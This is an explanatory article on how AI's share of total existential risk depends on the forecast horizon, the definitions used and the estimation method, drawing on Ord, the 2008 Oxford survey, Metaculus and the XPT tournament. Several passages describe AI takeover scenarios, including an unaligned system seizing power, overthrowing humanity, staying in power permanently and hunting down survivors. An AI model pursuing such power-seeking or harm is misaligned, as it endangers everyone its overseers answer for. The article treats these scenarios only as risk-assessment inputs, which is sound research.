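# How AI's Share of Existential Risk Changes Over Time

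## What does it mean for AI's share of existential risk to change?

Existential risk is the probability that, over a stated period, humanity goes extinct or suffers some other event that permanently destroys most of its long-term potential. The sources usually listed are advanced AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, and natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. AI's share is the part of the total that comes from AI. The size of this share and whether it grows as more powerful AI gets closer matter to people choosing which of these dangers to work on.

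AI's share of existential risk depends on both how dangerous AI is and how much risk other sources add before it arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arrival of very powerful AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that all other sources together carry 0.1% a year. If the AI arrives in 10 years, the other sources add about 1% by then, and AI accounts for roughly 91% of the risk up to and including its arrival. If it arrives in 80 years, the other sources add nearly 8%, and AI's share is about 55%. Someone who starts 80 years before the arrival and lives through 70 years without a catastrophe would see AI's share rise from 55% to 91%, even though AI's arrival is no more dangerous than before.

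### Basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples in which people survive when he discussed *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, with Andy Fitch. In one, civilization collapses and the environment is so ruined that humanity can never rebuild and lives by foraging from then on. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and nobody can ever escape its rule.

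*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of how technological progress affects survival, defines existential catastrophe more narrowly, as extinction or "an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". A permanent world dictatorship under which life is poor but bearable would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but probably not under this one. Ord's wider definition probably gives AI a larger share of the total risk, because AI might help keep such a dictatorship in power, whereas an asteroid is unlikely to lead to one.

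A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity but does not necessarily end its prospects. Even a very deadly event can fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Covid may have killed more than 25 million people but did not come close to ending humanity's future.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and its arrival date is when it first exists. Much of the literature deals with a stronger case, superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Background risk is existential risk from all sources other than AI.

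### Hazard rates and survival

To compare a danger that is present every year with one that may come all at once, it helps to have a common measure. The hazard rate, h, is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the standard formula for the probability S(t) that civilization survives to time t:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral is the area under the hazard rate curve from now until t. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the area over a century is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The probability of survival is then e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because each year's hazard rate applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. If the hazard rate doubled after year 50, the area would be 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the risk would be about 13.9%.

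Natural hazards contribute very little to background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard rate is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 1 in 8,700 over a century. The estimate is based on the record of large natural disasters and on how long other mammal species last. If background risk is much higher than these figures, nearly all of it must come from human activity.

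If the hazard rate stays above some fixed positive level, however low, the area under its curve grows without limit and the probability of survival falls towards zero. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard rate declines towards zero fast enough to keep the total area finite.

The total hazard rate is the sum of the rates from each source of danger, and h_AI is the part that comes from AI. The probability that an AI catastrophe happens before time T, and before any other existential catastrophe, is ∫₀ᵀ S(t) h_AI(t) dt. The probability that any existential catastrophe happens by then is 1 − S(T). AI's share of the risk up to T is the first probability divided by the second. This assigns each catastrophe to a single source, which is a simplification, since one danger can contribute to another.

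### State risk and transition risk

The hazard rate from asteroids hardly changes from one year to the next, whereas the danger from building a superintelligent system may be concentrated in a short period. Two widely used terms distinguish these cases. A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, while a transition risk comes from passing into a new condition and is faced once. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but notes that some mentions are older. Bostrom called the one-time kind "step risk". Ord called it "transition risk" in *The Precipice*, and that term has since become common.

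Asteroids are the simplest state risk. If no one tries to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear war is also a state risk, because each additional year with large arsenals and hostile governments adds another chance for a war to start. The first superintelligent system is the standard example of a transition risk. The probability that its makers fail to control it depends mainly on how well they have prepared. Waiting another decade to build it does not add ten more years of this risk, though it may change the chance of failure.

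In the slides for a January 2025 talk on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risks from transition risks by how each depends on technological progress. For a state risk, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology that humanity has reached. Moving through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the time spent there, and so halves the area under the curve. For a transition risk, the hazard rate depends on the speed of progress and is zero if progress stops. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is proportional to that speed, so going twice as fast doubles the rate and halves the time. The area then stays the same, unless the change of pace also leads people to take more or less care. The slides' examples of transition risks are a virology laboratory working at the frontier and the building of an AI "with unknown but immediate impact".

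The *State vs. step risk* entry argues that most existential risk must come from transitions, because state risks tend to be natural, transition risks tend to be man-made, and man-made risks are a much larger group. The inference is loose, since nuclear war is a man-made state risk, and a world in which many people can engineer pathogens would be dangerous for as long as it lasted. AI does not fit neatly into one class either. If each new generation of systems brought another chance of losing control, or if criminals and governments could misuse AI year after year, part of the risk from AI would build up over time, as the risk of nuclear war does.

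### Four quantities behind one phrase

A claim about AI's share of existential risk may refer to risk over the next year, up to a fixed date, or over the whole future. It may also loosely refer to the absolute size of AI risk rather than a share.

These quantities can differ greatly. In the invented case above, the AI arrives at the end of year 10, with a 10% risk at that moment and a background hazard rate of 0.1% a year. We now also assume that the background rate never changes, even after the AI arrives.

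| Period counted | Risk from AI | Background risk | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coming year | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Up to and including the arrival | 9.9% | 1.0% | 91% |
| The next 100 years | 9.9% | 8.7% | 53% |
| The whole future | 9.9% | 90.1% | 10% |

The AI column shows 9.9% instead of 10% because there is a 1% chance that some other catastrophe comes first. From the second row on, the absolute size of AI risk stays the same, while its share of total risk drops from 91% to 10%. Two people who agree on every assumption but have different periods in mind could therefore both be right when one says that AI is nearly all of existential risk and the other says that it is a small part.

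AI's share of a single year's risk changes the most. In this example it is zero for nine years, jumps to about 99% in the year of arrival, and returns to zero the year after. Real forecasters do not know the arrival date, so they would spread the jump over many years. Their estimate of AI's share of next year's risk would rise as arrival in that year became more likely.

The bottom row depends almost entirely on assuming that background risk continues forever. If background risk ended the day the AI arrived, AI's share would be 91% for both the next century and the whole future. An estimate of AI's share of "all future risk" therefore depends on an assumption, often unstated, about what the world is like after transformative AI.

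AI's share is also a fraction of total risk, so it can rise without any change in AI. Suppose that AI and all other sources each carry a risk of 10% over some period. Adding risks this small is accurate enough, so AI's share is one half. If the background risk then falls to 2.5%, AI's share becomes 80%. It also becomes 80% if AI risk falls to 5% and background risk to 1.25%, even though everyone is then much safer, including from AI. If AI risk instead doubled from 10% to 20% while background risk tripled from 10% to 30%, AI's share would drop to 40%, even though the world would be far more dangerous.

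Progress against pandemics could raise AI's share of existential risk. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord describes two technologies that would protect people against a wide range of pathogens, including new ones. One is sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an outbreak before anyone shows symptoms. The other is cleaning indoor air with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. If they worked as well as Ord hopes, they would lower the risk from engineered pandemics, and AI would account for a larger share of the total.

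### Changes in the danger and changes in knowledge

Estimates of a risk can change for two different reasons, which Ord distinguishes using the example of climate change. Scientists had used four standard scenarios for emissions over the century. The worst, RCP 8.5, no longer looks likely, and emissions are heading somewhere between the two lowest, partly because people acted to cut them. Ord calls this kind of change causal because human action reduced the danger.

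Over the same years the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, narrowed its likely range for the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk lay in the chance of a very high value, so the estimate of that risk fell. Ord calls this change evidential, because scientists had learned more about the climate's sensitivity to carbon but the sensitivity itself had not changed.

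Both changes raise AI's share only slightly, because *The Precipice* put the risk from climate change over the coming century at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. In 2024, Ord judged overall that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, with no clear direction. On that reading, AI's share did not clearly change in the four years after the book appeared, despite a great deal of news about AI.

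For AI, the two kinds of change are harder to distinguish. Ord worries that a race among the largest technology companies will push laboratories into riskier releases, which would increase the danger itself. If researchers discover that a method for controlling AI systems fails under pressure, the discovery changes the estimate of the danger, since the method was always unreliable. A new forecast of when advanced AI will arrive can reflect either kind of change. Forecasters may predict an earlier date because investors have doubled their spending, or because an existing technique works better than anyone expected.

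This limits what anyone can conclude from a series of estimates. If a forecaster puts AI's share of existential risk at 50% in one year and 70% a few years later, the share may have risen, or the first estimate may have been too low. In the second case, the share was closer to 70% all along, and anyone who relied on the first estimate gave AI too little weight.

### Where the question has come up

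Writers have mostly addressed AI's share indirectly, while working on other questions. Bostrom's 2014 book comes close to addressing it directly. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, Bostrom compared the two quantities that make up the share and judged the state risks of the period before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI.

In 2020 Michael Aird compiled Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list of questions whose answers could change the strategy of people who want to improve the far future. Aird asks how high total existential risk is and how it will change over time, and separately asks how high the risk from AI is. Aird does not list AI's share of the total as its own question. In a companion post on when best to work and donate, Convergence Analysis links how total risk changes over time to the choice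 between acting now and saving resources for a more decisive period.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) weighs AI risk against the sum of other existential risks, because delaying superintelligent AI would leave more time to make it safe but would also expose humanity for longer to other dangers that it could reduce. Bostrom returned to the subject of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers the interests of people alive today. Bostrom had also planned to cover the timing that minimizes existential risk, but left that for future work "which might never get done".

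It is hard to put a number on any of this by surveying people. A commenter on Aird's list had run internal surveys on similar questions at two research institutes, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The commenter reported that respondents interpreted the same question differently even after its wording had been settled, and suspected that many had no stable figure in mind and made one up on the spot.

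## What have published estimates put AI's share at?

Hardly anyone has directly estimated AI's share of existential risk in print, but several people have published estimates of both AI risk and total risk. Dividing the first by the second gives shares from about a quarter to two thirds. These estimates are personal judgments about events that have never happened, and the people who made them were often answering different questions.

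### A conference survey in 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the best guesses of participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median estimates for extinction before 2100 were 5% through superintelligent AI and 19% from any cause. AI's share was therefore 5/19, or about 26%.

AI tied at 5% with weapons made using molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom. The estimates were 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war, and 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic.

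The 26% is rough even as a summary of what the participants thought. The median answers on AI and on total risk probably came from different people, so it may be that nobody at the conference thought AI made up 26% of the risk. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

Nanotechnology no longer ranks near the top of such lists. Removing the two nanotechnology rows (5% for weapons and 0.5% for accidents) would lower the 2008 total to about 13.5% and raise AI's share by 11 points, to about 37%, even if no one's estimate of the risk from AI changed.

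### Ord's table of 2020

The most cited figures are Ord's, from *The Precipice*. They cover existential catastrophe in the broad sense, over the next 100 years.

| Source of risk | Chance over 100 years | Fraction of the 1 in 6 total |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 60% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 20% |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 20% |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 12% |
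| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% |
| Natural hazards | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% |

"Unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. It accounts for 60% of Ord's stated total risk of about 17%, but the shares in the last column add up to about 114% because the individual risks add up to 19%. This sum exceeds the stated total because Ord rounded the figures and because adding them counts a future twice if either of two catastrophes could have ended humanity in it. AI's share of the 19% is 53%. The calculations below use the 53% figure, because measuring against the sum allows one row to change while the others stay fixed.

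Nuclear war and climate change barely affect the result. Most of the non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics and two catch-all rows, unforeseen risks and "other" man-made risks. The "other" row includes dystopian societies, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, was surprised at how high the two catch-all rows were, since the unforeseen risks alone are about 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war. Together the two rows make up 28% of the sum, and they are the hardest to examine.

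Ord's 1 in 6 forecast already includes his expectation that people will take these risks more seriously in future, according to *xrisk questions*, a data file of published estimates. AI's share therefore depends partly on which dangers he expected people to act on.

Ord warned that each number "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If only the AI estimate changes, AI's share is 27% at a risk of 1 in 30 and 77% at 3 in 10. If the other estimates are also wrong by a factor of 3 in the opposite direction, the share could be as low as 11% or as high as 91%. If every estimate is three times too high, the share stays at 53%.

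Aird thought even this range was too narrow, and suggested that people may still be unsure of the order of magnitude after years of research. The true risk from AI could be 100 times lower than 1 in 10, but not 100 times higher, because no probability is greater than 1. If it were 1 in 1,000 and the other rows were unchanged, AI's share would be about 1%. A reader replied to Aird that the factor of 3 may reflect rounding. A number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2, so "within a factor of 3" and "the right order of magnitude" mean nearly the same thing.

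Aird also found it unclear what the AI row covers. The book mainly discusses an AI system that pursues its own goals and seizes power. An AI system might also make a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions, obey an owner who wants to dominate everyone else, give people what they think they value but would reject on reflection, or upset the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect of its ordinary work. The book mentions some of these other dangers, but Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it doesn't, and they add, say, another 1 in 20, AI's share rises from 53% to about 63%.

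### Ord's revision in 2024, and events since then

In 2024, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers, explaining that the old ones were heavily rounded and that none of the risks had moved very far.

Climate risk fell because extreme warming now looks less likely. When the book was written, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. Climate scientists have since become 95% confident that the warming would be below 5°C.

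Ord had several reasons for thinking nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone had expected when he was writing his book. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, could not be extended again beyond February 2026, which has now passed. Ord thought stockpiles, which had shrunk since 1986, would most likely start to grow again.

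Ord originally put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, partly because scientists knew of no way for a war fought with existing arsenals to kill everyone. Much larger arsenals would weaken that reason. But even tripling that estimate to 3 in 1,000 would lower AI's share by less than one percentage point.

Changes in pandemic risk could move the share much further, but Ord found changes in both directions. Covid showed that health agencies were weaker than they had seemed, and spending on defence against the next pandemic stayed low afterwards. Scientists continued research that makes pathogens more dangerous, despite a poor record of containing them in laboratories. AI adds to the danger by helping more people learn how to make a pathogen. But several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two. Halving the risk from engineered pandemics would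 raise AI's share from 53% to about 58%, and doubling it would lower the share to about 45%.

On AI, Ord counted the race between large companies as bad and governments' new interest as good. The move to language models had good and bad effects. The leading systems of 2019 were trained to win games and contained no information about human values. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, including books on ethics, so the difficulty is now getting them to adopt the values described there. Ord was also somewhat reassured that language models were not agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, but expected people to build agents from them. Companies have since done so, which makes this point less reassuring.

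Governments have also gone beyond the declarations of 2023. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). This makes it harder to argue that no government would ever restrict a leading model, but it is little evidence about whether such restrictions will prevent a catastrophe.

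### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

A more direct way to measure AI's share is to ask what the cause will be if a catastrophe happens. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have answered such questions since 2019. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports their answers as of July 2023. The forecasters gave AI a 41% chance of being the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. They gave nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change or attempts to engineer the climate 5%, and nanotechnology 3%.

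These figures add up to 109% because different groups of users answered each question. Scaling them down to total 100% puts AI's share at about 38%, which is still too high if some catastrophes would have a cause not on the list.

The question about AI kept the same form for years, so its history is better evidence of a change in opinion than a comparison between unrelated surveys. The answer stayed between 20% and 30% from September 2019 to September 2022, then ranged between 30% and 50%. The shift came around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mandel found a much flatter curve for nuclear war over the same years, despite the war in Ukraine. The forecasters had come to see AI as a larger part of the danger, but this may be because the danger had grown or because they had underestimated it before. They also had little to gain from accuracy, since nobody can score such a question until a catastrophe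 happens.

Some lists of forecasts can't be converted into shares. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that various events would kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten, including 23% for war and 22% for natural pandemics. The group let one event count under several headings, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count three times. The rows therefore can't be added up to get the total needed to calculate a share.

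The most useful recent figures come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. This time it asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the same threshold as in the XPT, its 2022 forecasting tournament. Respondents estimated the risk from AI and the risk from all causes, and the institute calculated each person's ratio, which avoids having to divide one group median by another.

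Experts' estimates of AI's share depended heavily on how fast AI advances. The survey described a rapid scenario, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and a slow one, in which it is only a capable assistant. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk up to 2100 to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

Nearly all of this difference seems to come from AI. In the rapid scenario, the experts' median was 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves 5% for everything else. In the slow scenario, the median for AI was 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for everything else. These remainders are approximate because medians cannot be combined exactly, but the experts appear to have expected about the same risk from other causes in both scenarios.

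If the two scenarios are equally likely and are the only possibilities, the average risk from AI is 6% and the average total risk is about 10.8%, so AI's share is about 55%. Simply averaging the two shares, 30% and 67%, gives 48.5%, which is too low because more of the catastrophes happen in the rapid scenario, so its share should count for more.

Other surveys give high estimates without identifying the cause of the risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports the answers of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate was 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not name a cause, and one respondent put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Reading the 25% as a figure for AI alone would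 be a mistake, as would comparing it with estimates for other risks made by less worried people.

The same problem affects "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes a disaster on this scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, which would leave almost no room for any other risk. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. This suggests that AI is the smaller danger, though a nuclear holocaust would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

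### Why these figures do not form a trend

The estimates that do yield a share look like a rising series when arranged by date.

| Estimate | What it covers | Who made it | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | Conference participants | 26% |
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | One philosopher | 53–60% |
| Metaculus, 2023 | Cause of a global catastrophe, if one occurs | Users of a forecasting website | 38–41% |
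| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | AI experts | About 30% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | AI experts | 67% |

The table is weak evidence that AI's share has risen since 2008, even though the first, second and last rows alone show it more than doubling. The same experts on the 2026 panel gave two answers in the same weeks that are 37 points apart, a larger gap than the one between the 2008 survey and *The Precipice*. Those two sources also used different definitions of catastrophe and slightly different periods, and *The Precipice* gives only Ord's estimate, while the survey covered a roomful of people.

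Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who believe AI is the main danger are more likely to work on it and to attend meetings about it. Several commenters on the 2026 survey of safety leaders made this point, and the organizers accepted that their sample probably leaned towards people concerned about AI. If such meetings became more common, the average published estimate could rise even if nobody changed their mind.

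### How far to trust the numbers

Some critics reject these estimates altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that a 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but argues that such forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful. The spread of estimates gives the objection some support. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

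The wording of a question can change the answers almost as much. According to titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates, whose median answers in percentages were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute first gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer as "1 in X". The medians dropped to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

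The estimate of total risk fell by a factor of 750,000 between the first method and the second, but AI's share, calculated by dividing the medians, only went from 40% to 50%. When a question pushes all answers up or down together, most of the error cancels out in the division. A share can therefore be steadier than the estimates used to calculate it, which are useless here as a guide to how much danger there is.

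Errors that affect some risks more than others do not cancel. Suppose that AI and nuclear war each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and that we know the nuclear figure exactly but our estimate for AI is equally likely to be 100 times too high or 100 times too low. We will then estimate AI's share of the two at either 99% or 1%, when the truth is 50%. The high estimate will put AI at the top of the list and attract attention, while the low one will lead people to drop it. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, because the top-ranked of several uncertain quantities is more likely than the rest to have been overestimated. Estimates of AI risk are especially prone to it because people know so little about the risk.

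A different habit, giving unlikely risks too high a probability out of caution, makes AI's share look too small. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and wants to avoid overconfidence, so he gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If someone puts AI at 10% and, out of similar caution, gives nine minor risks 1% each, AI's share comes out at 53%. If the nine risks really add up to 0.5%, it should be 95%.

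### What lower estimates would do to the share

One way to challenge Ord's figures is to break each catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. For AI to end humanity's prospects, people must first build a system that outperforms them at nearly everything. The system must then be able to overthrow them, have some reason to try, and stay in power permanently. If, for illustration, the first step has a probability of 1 in 2 and each of the three later steps has a probability of 1 in 5, given the steps before it, the total is 1 in 250, which is 25 times lower than Ord's 1 in 10.

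Even more has to go wrong for an engineered pandemic to kill everyone. A pathogen that deadly has to be biologically possible, and someone has to be able to make it and then release it. Governments must fail to contain the outbreak, and doctors must fail to find a treatment or vaccine in time. If the first condition has a 1 in 10 chance and each of the other four has a 1 in 5 chance, the risk is 1 in 6,250. Ord's figure is about 200 times higher.

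The effect on AI's share depends on what happens to the other rows. Counting only these two risks, AI's share rises from 75% on Ord's figures to 96%. In the whole table, with the other rows unchanged, it falls from 53% to below 7%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows. Nobody can break an unforeseen danger into steps, so a critic needs a separate argument about those rows before saying anything about AI's share.

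Multiplying steps can also make a risk look too small. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he assumed Trump had an even chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate strong enough to pass the early stages was also more likely to pass the later ones. Likewise, an AI system able to overthrow humanity would probably be good at staying in power, so the estimate of 1 in 5 for that last step may be much too low.

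When a risk has a long record, critics can start from data. The number of deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follows a power law, which means that the chance of an attack killing at least x people is proportional to x^(−k) for some constant k. When k is 1, an attack that kills ten times as many people is ten times as rare. titotal took the curve from a study of more than 13,000 attacks and extended it to a death toll equal to the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism over 50 years, though titotal advises readers not to take the figure very seriously.

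The data cover about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. Over those seven, the probability falls by a factor of 10 million if the slope k is 1, and by a factor of 100 trillion if k is 2. The slope varied considerably even within the study period, and a slight downward bend in the line could make the estimated probability 1,000 times smaller. New technology could also make the probability higher than the pattern implies.

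The same approach applied to past wars can put the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at a few in a trillion. Ord's 1 in 1,000 over a century is about 1 in 100,000 a year, although it also includes catastrophes that leave survivors. The usual objection to very low estimates is that we cannot be more confident in a model's answer than in the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the extrapolation is badly wrong, and that if it is, the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. This possibility alone contributes 1 in 10 million a year, tens of thousands of times more than the model's answer. A very low result therefore means little unless we are almost sure that the method works at scales where nobody has tested it.

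This dispute affects AI's share less than its size suggests. Removing nuclear war from Ord's table would raise AI's share by about a quarter of a percentage point. Removing it from the 2008 survey, which put nuclear war at 1% out of a total of 19%, would raise AI's share from 26% to about 28%.

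## Does AI's share grow when forecasts look further ahead?

Most published estimates of AI's share cover a single period. Testing whether the share depends on how far ahead people look requires asking the same people about the same risks for several dates. The largest study to do this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median answers of its superforecasters imply that AI accounts for about 1% of the risk of a global catastrophe up to 2030, 19% up to 2050, and 24% up to 2100.

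### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute on the tournament's biological questions. A companion post on AI by Rose Hadshar and the institute mistakenly swaps the two numbers, giving 80 superforecasters, but its table lists answers from 88. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the rest worked on pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate, or existential risk in general.

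Participants first answered alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the teams mixed the two groups. In the fourth stage, each team read another team's arguments before its members gave their final answers. There were 59 questions, many covering several dates. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes.

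Paying people for accurate forecasts of extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be alive to be paid if it happened. Even for lesser disasters, a question about 2100 takes most of a century to settle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposed also testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. The XPT used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for all dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and the people whose predictions came closest got the highest scores. The organizers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

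A high reciprocal score shows that someone knows what other people think, but they may or may not be right about the world. The high scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The median superforecaster estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% overall and 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth. However, superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. The high scorers also gave lower estimates for the other dangers, so their answers are not clear evidence that AI's share is smaller.

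### The risk of a global catastrophe

The superforecasters' median estimates for an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years were as follows.

| Cause of global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Natural hazards | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
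| AI divided by all causes | 1% | 19% | 24% |
| Nuclear weapons divided by all causes | 59% | 48% | 44% |

The table has no row for pandemics because the published pandemic figures cover only 2100. The organizers feared that months of written discussion about deadly pathogens would produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' medians were 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones.

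AI's share rises mostly because the forecasters expected almost no danger from AI before 2030. Subtracting each column from the next gives the risk for each period. AI makes up 0.72 of the 3 percentage points of risk between 2031 and 2050, or 24%, and 1.4 of the 5.2 points between 2051 and 2100, or 27%. Between these two periods, the risk from AI falls from about 0.036% a year to 0.028%, but its share rises slightly because the yearly risk from everything else falls faster.

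These shares are rough because, as in the 2008 survey, the median for AI risk and the median for total risk may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the risk from AI at 1%, 2%, and 6%, and the risk from all causes at 10%, 4%, and 12%. The medians are 2% and 10%, which gives a share of 20%. But the forecasters' own shares are 10%, 50%, and 50%, so the median share is 50%.

The error in the XPT is probably smaller than that. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If ranking the participants by their estimates gave the same order on both questions, both medians would come from the same person, and dividing one by the other would give AI's share of the risk in that person's forecast.

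### The risk of extinction

The tournament counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Here AI's share rises more steeply.

| Cause of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Natural hazards | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI divided by all causes | 1% | 10% | 38% |
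| Nuclear weapons divided by all causes | 10% | 3% | 7% |

For the years from 2051 to 2100 alone, AI makes up half of the extinction risk.

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Hadshar and the institute overstate the extinction gap as roughly a factor of ten, when it is a factor of three by 2050 and five by 2100. For the period up to 2030, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause either outcome.

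The reversal occurs because the superforecasters' medians imply that an AI catastrophe is more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures gives odds of about 1 in 54 for a nuclear catastrophe and 1 in 6 for an AI catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive at least the first blasts of a nuclear war, whereas an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors. Several XPT teams doubted that an AI system would do this. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and others that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to find isolated tribes who posed no threat to it.

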